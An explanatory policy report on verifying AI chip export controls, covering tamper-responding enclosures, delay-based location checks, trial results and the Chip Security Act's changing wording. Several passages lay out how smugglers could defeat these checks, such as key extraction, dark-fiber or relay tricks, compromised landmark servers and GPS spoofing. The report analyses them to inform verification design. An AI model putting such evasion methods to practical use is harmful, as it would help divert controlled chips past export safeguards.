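In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted the keys from an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, without attacking its enclosure. They used a flaw in IBM's banking software to make the module export its keys in a form that they could crack. A similar flaw in the guarantee processor's software could expose the keys inside a FlexHEG enclosure, even with every wire in the mesh intact.

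Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the IBM and Private Machines enclosures work, probably because the makers rely partly on secrecy. FlexHEG couldn't easily rely on secrecy, because its designers want rival states to trust it and so propose to publish the design and let outsiders audit it. This openness would help outsiders look for hidden backdoors, but it would also give attackers a detailed description of the sensors they must defeat.

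A bank can also recover from a false alarm fairly easily, because it keeps protected backups of its keys and can load them into another module. Backing up a chip's device key would undermine its purpose, since anyone who obtained the copy could impersonate the chip. So after a false alarm, someone would have to establish that the chip was the original and had not been altered, and then give it a new key.

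### Heat, connections and repairs

O'Gara and colleagues write that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. The EOSS seal is also a low-power device. Two AA lithium cells hold roughly 10 to 20 watt-hours, so a seal that runs on them for two years uses about a thousandth of a watt on average. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about a million times as much.

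The chip's heat has to leave the enclosure without creating an opening for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the enclosure's wall. It could fit between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, but then it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Or it could surround the cooling plate too, but then air or liquid has to cross the wall. For air, they suggest a metal foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a probe. For liquid, they suggest a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

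Attackers can chill or overheat a chip to interfere with its memory or logic, so the enclosure may need temperature sensors. An AI chip also heats up quickly when a large job starts and cools when the job ends, so the designers have to set the alarm limits outside that normal range.

Data also has to cross the enclosure wall. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory and up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between processors. FlexHEG keeps the memory traffic inside the enclosure. Traffic between chips usually has to leave, and anyone could then tap or alter it unless the chips encrypt it.

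Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate of the cost. They assume 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second that an H100 can perform:

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

Encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11%. Circuits built for encryption could do this more efficiently. Nvidia has since made progress for commercial reasons. According to VentureBeat, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. This protects data on the cables, but a FlexHEG enclosure would still need sensors to detect someone opening it.

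Repairs may be harder to accommodate. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Not every fault requires opening a chip's enclosure, but technicians do need to replace broken parts. An attacker could pose as a technician or time an attack to coincide with a repair.

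A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack, but it is more likely to contain a broken part. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight chips would have about a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a rack of 72 would have about a 97% chance. The owner could install spare chips and leave the failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in Nvidia's racks, where chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where chips form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

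One partial solution, following EOSS, is to put the parts that wear out beyond the protected wall. Technicians could then replace fans, pumps and power supplies as freely as IAEA staff replace AA cells. They still couldn't reach a failed memory chip, because the enclosure has to protect the memory.

### Shipping and false alarms

A server may spend weeks in transit without mains power, and its enclosure's sensors can't detect tampering without electricity. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries, or a continuous power supply during shipping, similar to the refrigeration that some goods already receive. But a dropped crate or a very cold aircraft hold could also trigger sensors that are powered in transit. The designers would have to make them sensitive enough to detect a fine probe without reacting to ordinary freight handling.

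Another design needs no battery because the enclosure itself is a PUF. The device derives its key by measuring irregularities in the walls each time it starts. Drilling through a wall while the power was off would change the measurements, and the device could no longer compute the key. The measurement might take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne consider too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the circuit would switch to continuous monitoring after recovering the key.

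Rough handling would remain a problem, because a knock that permanently changed the wall's electrical properties would destroy the key, just as drilling would. Error correction can allow for small changes in an intact wall, but the more change it allows, the larger the hole an attacker might be able to make unnoticed.

Even reliable enclosures would raise many false alarms if there were enough of them. Suppose there are 100,000 enclosures, each with one AI chip, and one false trigger per 1,000 enclosures a year. Then 100 chips a year, or about two a week, would lose their keys without any tampering. The false-trigger rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

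A company training a model could probably tolerate that. In a run the size of Meta's, it could expect two or three false triggers in 54 days, on top of the hundreds of interruptions that Meta had anyway. If the enclosures permanently disabled their chips, the company would lose 0.1% of its chips a year. Petrie and Aarne's rough threshold for a significant burden is a 1–2% increase in cost.

The verifier would have more trouble, because if smugglers opened 20 enclosures in the same year, it would have to investigate 120 missing keys, 100 of them erased by false triggers. It might be tempted to accept malfunction as an explanation, which smugglers could then use too. If each enclosure held eight chips and the rate per enclosure stayed the same, there would be only 12 or 13 false triggers a year, but each would affect eight chips.

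The alarms might also come in clusters. A cooling failure that overheated a whole hall, or a manufacturing fault in one batch of sensors, could trigger thousands of enclosures in an afternoon. O'Gara and colleagues argue that chip designers and users will want proof of high reliability before they adopt such enclosures. To show with 95% confidence that the false-trigger rate is no higher than one in 1,000 a year, a manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false trigger.

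### Prototypes and readiness

There is still little public evidence from working hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power consumption and doesn't test the enclosure. They also cite a prototype that senses intrusion by radio, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet extensively tested existing tamper protections on the kind of chips used to train AI.

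At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build the enclosures. In a recruitment post advertising for an engineer to design and prototype hardware, jonathan h writes that the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. Such a strong claim needs support from outside testers, much as the IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in its seals. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, covered physical protection for FlexHEG and warned that existing methods have limitations when an attacker has unlimited time with the hardware.

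In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. A month later, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* called for AI chips that protect the models running on them even under physical attack. The standard doesn't show that such chips exist, but it may encourage companies to pay for them, because a developer protecting a valuable model from theft needs much of the same protection that chip governance does.

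Petrie and colleagues, the designers of FlexHEG, are confident that some version of it is technically feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can check. They want an enclosure that resists even governments. In the companion report, Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

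Estimates of the time needed depend heavily on the version. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment would take two to four years if the parts fit easily into current hardware. They estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years if manufacturers have to build FlexHEG into new chips, counting from the start of that work until the new chips displace the old ones in advanced AI development. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would reach that point between about the start of 2029 and early 2033.

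As a nearer-term option, Petrie and Aarne propose a simpler enclosure that only leaves evidence of tampering. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years, with a usable result in one to three years. They suggest looking at seals, locks and cameras, including techniques from nuclear monitoring. It probably wouldn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, but an inspector would have to be let into the data center.

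## Verifying where a chip is

A tamper-responding enclosure can protect a chip's device key, but the chip can sign messages with that key anywhere, so a signature doesn't show where the chip is. To check its location, a verifier can measure how long the chip takes to respond to a message. This technique, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, is a popular proposal for the location checks in the Chip Security Act. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already use pings to check where their stored data is.

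### Timing a signed reply

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place. It combines the signed challenge that identifies a chip with a timer:

1. The server generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer when the signature arrives, and checks the signature.
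4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, the distance *d* between the server and whatever signed the number is limited by

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fiber. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fiber. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the server does all the timing.

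*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gives an example based on real internet timings. A Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the round trip takes about 9.3 milliseconds, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and is very unlikely to be in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka. It could be in China or elsewhere, so someone has to investigate.

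These limits use the speed of light in fiber. An attacker could in principle beat them with a radio or laser link, but nothing could beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum. However, honest chips would often fail this stricter test. The Tokyo chip's reply would only show that it was within 1,400 km of Osaka, an area that includes part of northeastern China. After trying some real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought honest chips might fail more than half the time.

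Most of the wasted time comes from the network. Cables don't run straight, and routers hold up traffic. The chip also needs time to sign, and in most servers an ordinary processor passes messages to and from the AI chip. Each wasted millisecond adds 100 km to the fiber limit. An anonymous technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based on interviews with seven professors, suggests that each landmark server should repeat the measurement, perhaps 20 times, and keep the fastest reply. This works because congestion can only delay a reply.

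### Overlapping circles and added delay

Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, so by the fiber limit the chip is within 400 km. Another server in Penang, about 600 km from Singapore and on the other side of Kuala Lumpur, also gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be where the 400 km circles around the two servers overlap, an area about 200 km wide and 530 km long, roughly a seventh the size of either circle.

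For export control, the server in Singapore would have been enough, because no part of China is within 400 km of it. Verification is harder in places such as Gdansk, Poland, which is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A verifier there would need very fast replies from a server on the Polish side.

The chip's owner can delay the replies, which makes the circles bigger, but the chip's true position stays inside every circle. The owner can therefore make the chip look farther away but not nearer. For example, a chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner could lengthen that to 50 or 500 milliseconds but couldn't shorten it to 4 milliseconds.

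AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that long delays in a chip's replies would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. Shorter delays would look less suspicious. The simplest rule sets a fixed time limit for each server and treats any slower reply as a failure to show that the chip is in a permitted place.

The rule that a chip can't look nearer than it is holds only when distance is calculated from the physical limit on signal speed. Some systems try to be more precise by estimating distance from typical internet delays. The anonymous outline describes landmark servers pinging each other to learn how delay relates to distance on their part of the network. An attacker can exploit those estimates by leasing "dark fiber", unused cable that avoids the usual detours and congestion. Shanghai is about 1,400 km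 from Osaka, so a straight fiber would cut the 48.5-millisecond round trip to about 14. A verifier who assumed ordinary internet delays would then place the chip much closer to Osaka than it was. A limit of 9.3 milliseconds at the Osaka server would still reject a chip in Shanghai, but a limit of 20 would not.

Brass and Aarne estimate that one strand of dark fiber costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month. Some attackers would already have a suitable line. They also cite experiments in which researchers shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km by adding delay, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

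An attacker could also break into the landmark servers and make them report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a result in which controlling a third of the servers shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Servers close to a restricted country give the most useful measurements there, but they may also be the easiest for that country's agents to reach.

### What a fast reply proves

A valid reply within the time limit proves that something holding the device key answered from inside the circle, and it must have been the chip itself if the key has never left the chip.

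A smuggler might move a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer behind. The computer can't sign the random number it receives, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which makes the reply late. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key and copied it to the computer, the computer can return a valid signature on time while the chip is used in China. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat key extraction as the main security problem for this kind of location check. Every chip has its own key, so the smuggler would need to repeat the extraction for each one.

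Petrie and colleagues point out that an enclosure that erases the key when someone opens it would make the location result more trustworthy. The check doesn't need the rest of their FlexHEG design. They also describe a version that reveals less about the owner. The chip sends the challenge to the landmark server and times the reply, without necessarily identifying itself. It then signs a statement that it is in a permitted area, and nobody else learns the measurement. In that version, the verifier has to trust the chip's timer and software as well as its key.

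Another approach identifies the chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes running test functions on each chip before sale to measure these differences and record them as a fingerprint. After the sale, a landmark server sends a challenge that makes the chip run the functions again, and checks both the fingerprint and the response time. Tee and Happel identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

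The time a fingerprint takes could be a serious problem, because it could hide the delay from relaying a challenge to a chip elsewhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured related differences in memory delays, and one pass over a B200 took about 2.5 seconds. Forwarding a challenge from Singapore to Shenzhen and back would add only about 26 milliseconds. If a fingerprint also took about 2.5 seconds, the verifier would have to predict the chip's working time to within about 1% to notice the relay.

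### Servers and cost

In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a worldwide scheme to show that chips were outside restricted countries would need several dozen landmark servers at most. Several servers could cover each region far from China and Russia, such as South America or Australia. East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city or subregion.

They expected the scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They very tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year after that. At the top of those ranges, 40 servers would cost $900,000 over three years.

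More recent estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same yearly range, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. These estimates may be higher partly because they aim for more precise locations. AI Frontiers says that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network concentrated around the countries of most concern for smuggling could probably be smaller.

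Even $12.5 million is only about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The verifier could also rent capacity from cloud companies instead of installing its own machines. Transformer reports that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service.

### How accurate the trials have been

Alpay and Alpay tested how well internet timing could locate AI chips they rented. They measured the delay from one machine, supposed to be in Sofia, to 30 public reference points. Each delay limits how far away the machine can be, which places it within a circle around that reference point. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They could rule out 9 of the 11 places they compared, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

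Sending signals to the rented machine from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, worked much better. Measurements from 168 of these devices placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to a circle with a radius of 79 km around that device. For an older V100 chip, no reliable device was as close, so the smallest circle had a radius of 298 km, and the final estimate was within 270 km of the declared site.

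One more RIPE Atlas device had reported a reply that was impossibly fast for its registered position. Alpay and Alpay discarded the device because they judged that its position had been registered wrongly. A government's landmark servers would need similar checks, since an error in a server's recorded position would misplace the circle within which the chip could be.

The trial is good evidence about the network but weaker evidence about chips, because Alpay and Alpay timed an open network port on the machine without requiring the chip to sign anything, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Their accuracy was in line with earlier internet studies. The anonymous outline cites precision of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and similar precision with 450 in the United States.

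There is less evidence about chips that sign their replies. Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, which in that paper means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and using a base station at the approved site as the landmark, which would remove much of the network between the two. The verifier checks each reply separately, so it needs a time limit that 99.9% of honest replies can meet. An attacker can use the gap between the fastest honest reply and that limit to hide a relay.

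In a simulation by Rajaraman and colleagues, honest replies over ordinary 5G took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. Settings designed for low delay cut the gap between the fastest and slowest replies to 2.60 milliseconds, though a detour through about 260 km of fiber could still go undetected. The verifier rejected every reply sent through a 300 km relay with these settings, but only did so at 2,000 km with ordinary 5G. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated only one device on an otherwise idle base station, and they have not built the chip. Existing chips could not use the system, and each approved site would need a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier.

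### Nvidia's software and a competitor

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature. The feature, an optional software update, would estimate a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers and would come first to Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services. That description is too vague to show whether the feature could distinguish a chip in Gdansk from one in Kaliningrad.

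At about the same time, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in service for monitoring large numbers of chips. It is now generally available and free. The data center operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia data on temperature, power use, faults and configuration, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The chip also signs measurements of its own state, which Nvidia compares with the expected values every day or on request.

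Nvidia says operators can use the released service to group servers by physical or cloud location, but its description doesn't mention measuring location from delays. An operator's label for a group of servers is a declaration, and a smuggler could make a false one. The signed checks also work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The agent can monitor H100s and H200s, but Fleet Intelligence can't attest to their identity, and both types were among the chips in the Super Micro case.

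Fleet Intelligence is mainly useful to an honest operator who wants to keep expensive equipment running. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can disable or remove such a software agent. An honest owner could still use software like this to support a claim about location if it included signed and timed replies. Against a smuggler, the verifier would need a rule requiring every chip to answer.

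GeoComply, a company that checks users' locations for regulated businesses, promotes a competing system in *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. The system uses signed replies and overlapping circles, as in the method above. Its landmark servers also ping each other, so false times from one server would conflict with its neighbours' measurements. GeoComply says it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. That is true of distance limits based on the speed of light, but not of distance estimates based on typical delays. The paper gives no measured accuracy, and GeoComply has a commercial interest in the bill that the paper recommends.

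### Satellites, visits and returned chips

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing internet replies. A GPS receiver can find its position to within about 3 m in good conditions. But the receiver calculates the position itself, so a verifier who accepts its report has to trust the signals that reached it. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. In another demonstration, researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments revealing the deception. The signals also often don't get through the walls of a data center.

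Some newer satellite signals carry a digital signature, which makes them harder to forge. The anonymous outline suggests using signed signals from Europe's Galileo system near borders, where network timing may not be precise enough. The chip's owner would have to install an antenna. Brass and Aarne warn that an attacker may still be able to record a genuine signal and replay it.

Physical audits can check on chips during shipping and storage, when timing-based location checks don't work. A boxed chip has no power or network connection, so landmark servers can't locate it. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went on to China before the buyer had installed them. A location check would have shown only that the chips had never answered from their declared site. An inspector could have visited the warehouse, but prosecutors say the defendants had prepared for inspections. Avellar and Grunewald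 report that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, and they recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and probing the machines to confirm that they work.

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss requiring owners to send in randomly selected chips. The Commerce Department would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return it. A few requests would add little work for the owner, because data centers already remove faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. The receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff.

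The 48-hour deadline limits how far away the chip can have been, as the timer does in a ping, but it leaves enough time for a long flight. A smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours and hand it to an approved courier there. The requirement would still be a nuisance for someone with thousands of diverted chips, since they would have to be able to remove any one of them from a working server and get it across a border at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate returns, on-site inspections and delay-based checks as highly effective, and suggest using the cheap remote check continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

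### Presence and non-removal

IAEA inspectors usually establish that an item is still in place by using seals and camera footage to show that it didn't leave. The IAEA seldom tracks the item's position directly. Most nuclear material stays in a few known buildings for years, and a fuel assembly can't sign a message to help verify its location.

The IAEA's monitor for railcars that carry spent fuel is an exception, because it includes satellite positioning. A loaded railcar is supposed to leave the building, so the IAEA can't rely on showing that it stayed there, and it can't put cameras along the whole track. The receiver also has a much better view of the sky than a chip in a data center.

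Proof that nothing was removed depends on continuity of knowledge, so a long gap in the footage may require a recount. A location check doesn't depend on earlier checks. If a chip doesn't respond for a month and then replies quickly to the server in Singapore, the verifier again knows roughly where it is, provided the key is still secure. The reply doesn't show where the chip was during that month or what it was doing. More frequent checks would shorten such gaps. A chip that replies every hour can't have been away for more than an hour, which is too short for a smuggler to get much use out of it in another country.

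But a chip can reach a forbidden user without leaving the permitted area. The circle in the B200 trial, with a radius of 79 km, covers nearly 20,000 square kilometres, enough to contain a large city and its suburbs. If the licensed buyer sold its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary across town, every chip could keep responding on time. A camera at the data center's loading dock might record the servers leaving.

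## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require some method of detecting diverted chips. That method could involve pinging chips from a landmark server, or it could involve visits from an auditor. No US law yet requires exported chips to respond to such pings.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in their AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 3447 on 15 May with seven colleagues from both parties. The Senate companion bill is S. 1705.

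The sponsors have since loosened that demand. A draft substitute for the *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, shows the deleted May wording beside the new. In August, Huizenga reworked the act as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

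### How the wording changed

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year | One year |
| What they must verify | Location | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | The same | A mechanism's failure to rule out diversion, including when there is evidence of tampering |
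| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require any that it finds appropriate | The same | Commerce may require them |

The May bill would have had every covered chip "outfitted with" mechanisms for verifying location. In July, the sponsors changed this to "secured by" and added a list of examples. Nobody can outfit a chip with an annual audit, but an audit can arguably help to secure one. The July and August texts list four options:

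- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based checks by a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary decides can verify location "with significant confidence"

The March text also includes audits and pings. Rehman reads it as requiring only one of about four options, with Commerce choosing which.

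All the 2025 texts cover chips and computers in four of the Commerce Department's export-control categories (3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090 and 4A003.z) and any categories that replace them. The versions from July onward also let the Secretary limit the requirement to products marketed for AI data centers. That would exempt ordinary gaming cards, but some of those can run AI models. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, was powerful enough that US officials restricted its sale to China in 2023.

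The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would need no mechanism until its owner moved it legally, and a smuggler has no reason to do that.

### What each option would establish

A good audit tests device keys as well as reading serial numbers. It can establish a lot about the day of the visit but little about the months between visits, like nuclear material accountancy without containment and surveillance. Commerce could add seals or cameras, because the bill's definition includes any "physical security mechanism", but neither is among the four listed options.

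An owner who knows the inspection date can also prepare for it. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had dummy servers ready when inspectors came. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" for this reason and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations, but "periodic" would also cover visits on the same date every year.

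If an owner lends chips to a forbidden user for 90 days, a single visit on a random day of the year has about a 25% chance (90 ÷ 365) of falling within that period. An owner who knows the date in advance can reduce the chance to zero. The phrase "audits or inventories" does not specify who counts the chips, so Commerce would have to decide whether owners may count their own.

To certify its chips, a company has to show Commerce that it keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them, so a manufacturer couldn't certify servers it had sold to someone else. Certification seems designed for large US cloud companies with data centers abroad, which would risk their export licences by lying. A certificate is still closer to a state's declaration of its nuclear material than to an inspector's check of that declaration. It would also be accurate if the company rented all its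 chips to a Chinese customer over the internet, because the chips wouldn't have moved.

Of the named options, only pings get evidence from the chip itself, though they can't locate a boxed chip or show who is using one. The fourth option could allow better methods, such as the random returns that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, but the Act doesn't define "significant confidence".

The August wording requires only one mechanism per chip. Commerce could combine continuous pings with surprise visits, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but it could instead accept an annual certificate.

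### Who has to report a missing chip

The 2025 texts require export licence holders to tell Commerce promptly if they obtain "credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been subject to tampering, including attempts to fake its location. A licence holder that asks its customers few questions may never obtain such information.

The March text would fix much of this by requiring Commerce to write a rule that makes companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If Commerce chose pings, companies would have to report a chip that stopped responding and did not resume, even if nobody knew why.

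The March text is narrower in another respect. If a licensed buyer in Kuala Lumpur sold its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city, the 2025 texts would require a report because the user had changed. The March text might not require one unless Commerce treated the subsidiary as a destination of concern.

Every version of the Act allows Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user, but none requires it to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a later treaty. The record would be the closest thing in the Act to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. In August 2025 the drafters had still not decided what it should contain, as a bracketed note left in the amendment shows: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

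### Stronger mechanisms and kill switches

The May bill would have required Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip has been computing. The August amendment mentions neither, although the Secretary could still study them under a general heading. It keeps the study of ways to prevent tampering and adds a requirement to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. That estimate would be useful because Petrie and Aarne found this cost hard to estimate even for the best existing enclosures.

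The schedule is slow because Commerce would have two years to finish the study and up to two more to require anything that came out of it. The August amendment also appears to have a drafting error, since the report to Congress on the study's results is due a year before the study itself.

The July and August texts contain a clause about kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under this clause, nothing in the Act requires Commerce to demand mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, but the clause does not explicitly ban kill switches. The Act also does not require location checks built into the hardware. A tamper-responding enclosure that erased only the device key might be compatible with the clause, because the chip could still compute. An enclosure that burned out the chip would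 be the kind of mechanism the clause describes.

Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, cosponsors the Act. Reuters reported that he had been planning a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Act adopts only the tracking. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

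### The IAEA's right to use its own equipment

The IAEA's rights come from agreements with states. Under its model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which dates from the early 1970s, the state must enable the agency to apply its own seals and arrange to use its own surveillance equipment. The two sides settle the details for each site in separate arrangements. Once they have agreed on a seal, agency staff attach and check it, and the operator cannot provide a certificate instead.

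Under the model agreement, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' or a week's notice of a routine inspection, depending on the site. It may also carry out some routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling, so that sites cannot always prepare for them. No version of the Chip Security Act has an equivalent provision.

| | Who installs | Who reads | Who reports a problem |
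|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA seals and cameras | IAEA staff | IAEA staff | The IAEA, to its board |
| On-site audits | Nobody, unless Commerce adds seals or cameras | An auditor, whom Commerce would have to specify | The licence holder, to Commerce |
| Company certification | The company running the chips | The same company | The licence holder, to Commerce |
| Pings | The chipmaker, through software or firmware | Whoever runs the landmark server | The licence holder, to Commerce |

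The last column follows the 2025 texts for chips. Under the March text, Commerce's rule would settle who has to report.

Commerce could do more of this work itself. The 2025 texts let it verify a chip's ownership and location in any way it considers appropriate, so it could run the landmark servers or send its own inspectors. A safeguards agreement can give IAEA inspectors the right to enter a building in Malaysia, but a US statute can't give Commerce's inspectors that right. Commerce would need the consent of the owner or the host government, which it could perhaps obtain as a condition of the export licence.

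The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require $12 million in government spending from 2026 to 2031. That is slightly less than one year's cost for the largest landmark network that IAPS has priced. If Commerce chose pings on that scale, companies would have to pay for most of the servers or Congress would have to provide more money.

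### The arguments over feasibility

Supporters mostly argue from national security. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips has to be confident that China's military won't get them. The advocacy group FDD Action made a similar case in its *Action Alert* (2026) the day before the committee met.

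According to the bill's introductory findings, easier detection of smuggling could also allow the United States to relax some export controls and let partner countries receive larger shipments with less delay. Huizenga likewise presents the bill as a way of "scaling up best security practices", according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

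In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In December 2026, Huang acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled there.

The industry's remaining objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In another letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations argued for years of further review and wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety legislation, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without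 deploying it. The group also points out that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. Software could add location to that data, it says.

The association's objection applies much more to pings than to audits, which are already established and tested. It could still affect which option Commerce chooses. The Act requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and the March text adds "to the maximum extent practicable". A company that preferred annual certificates could use those phrases to argue against pings. CAIS Action Fund is right that the associations' condition cannot be met in advance, but the public evidence for signed location checks still comes from small demonstrations. Commerce could start with one chip generation or a few countries, then expand.

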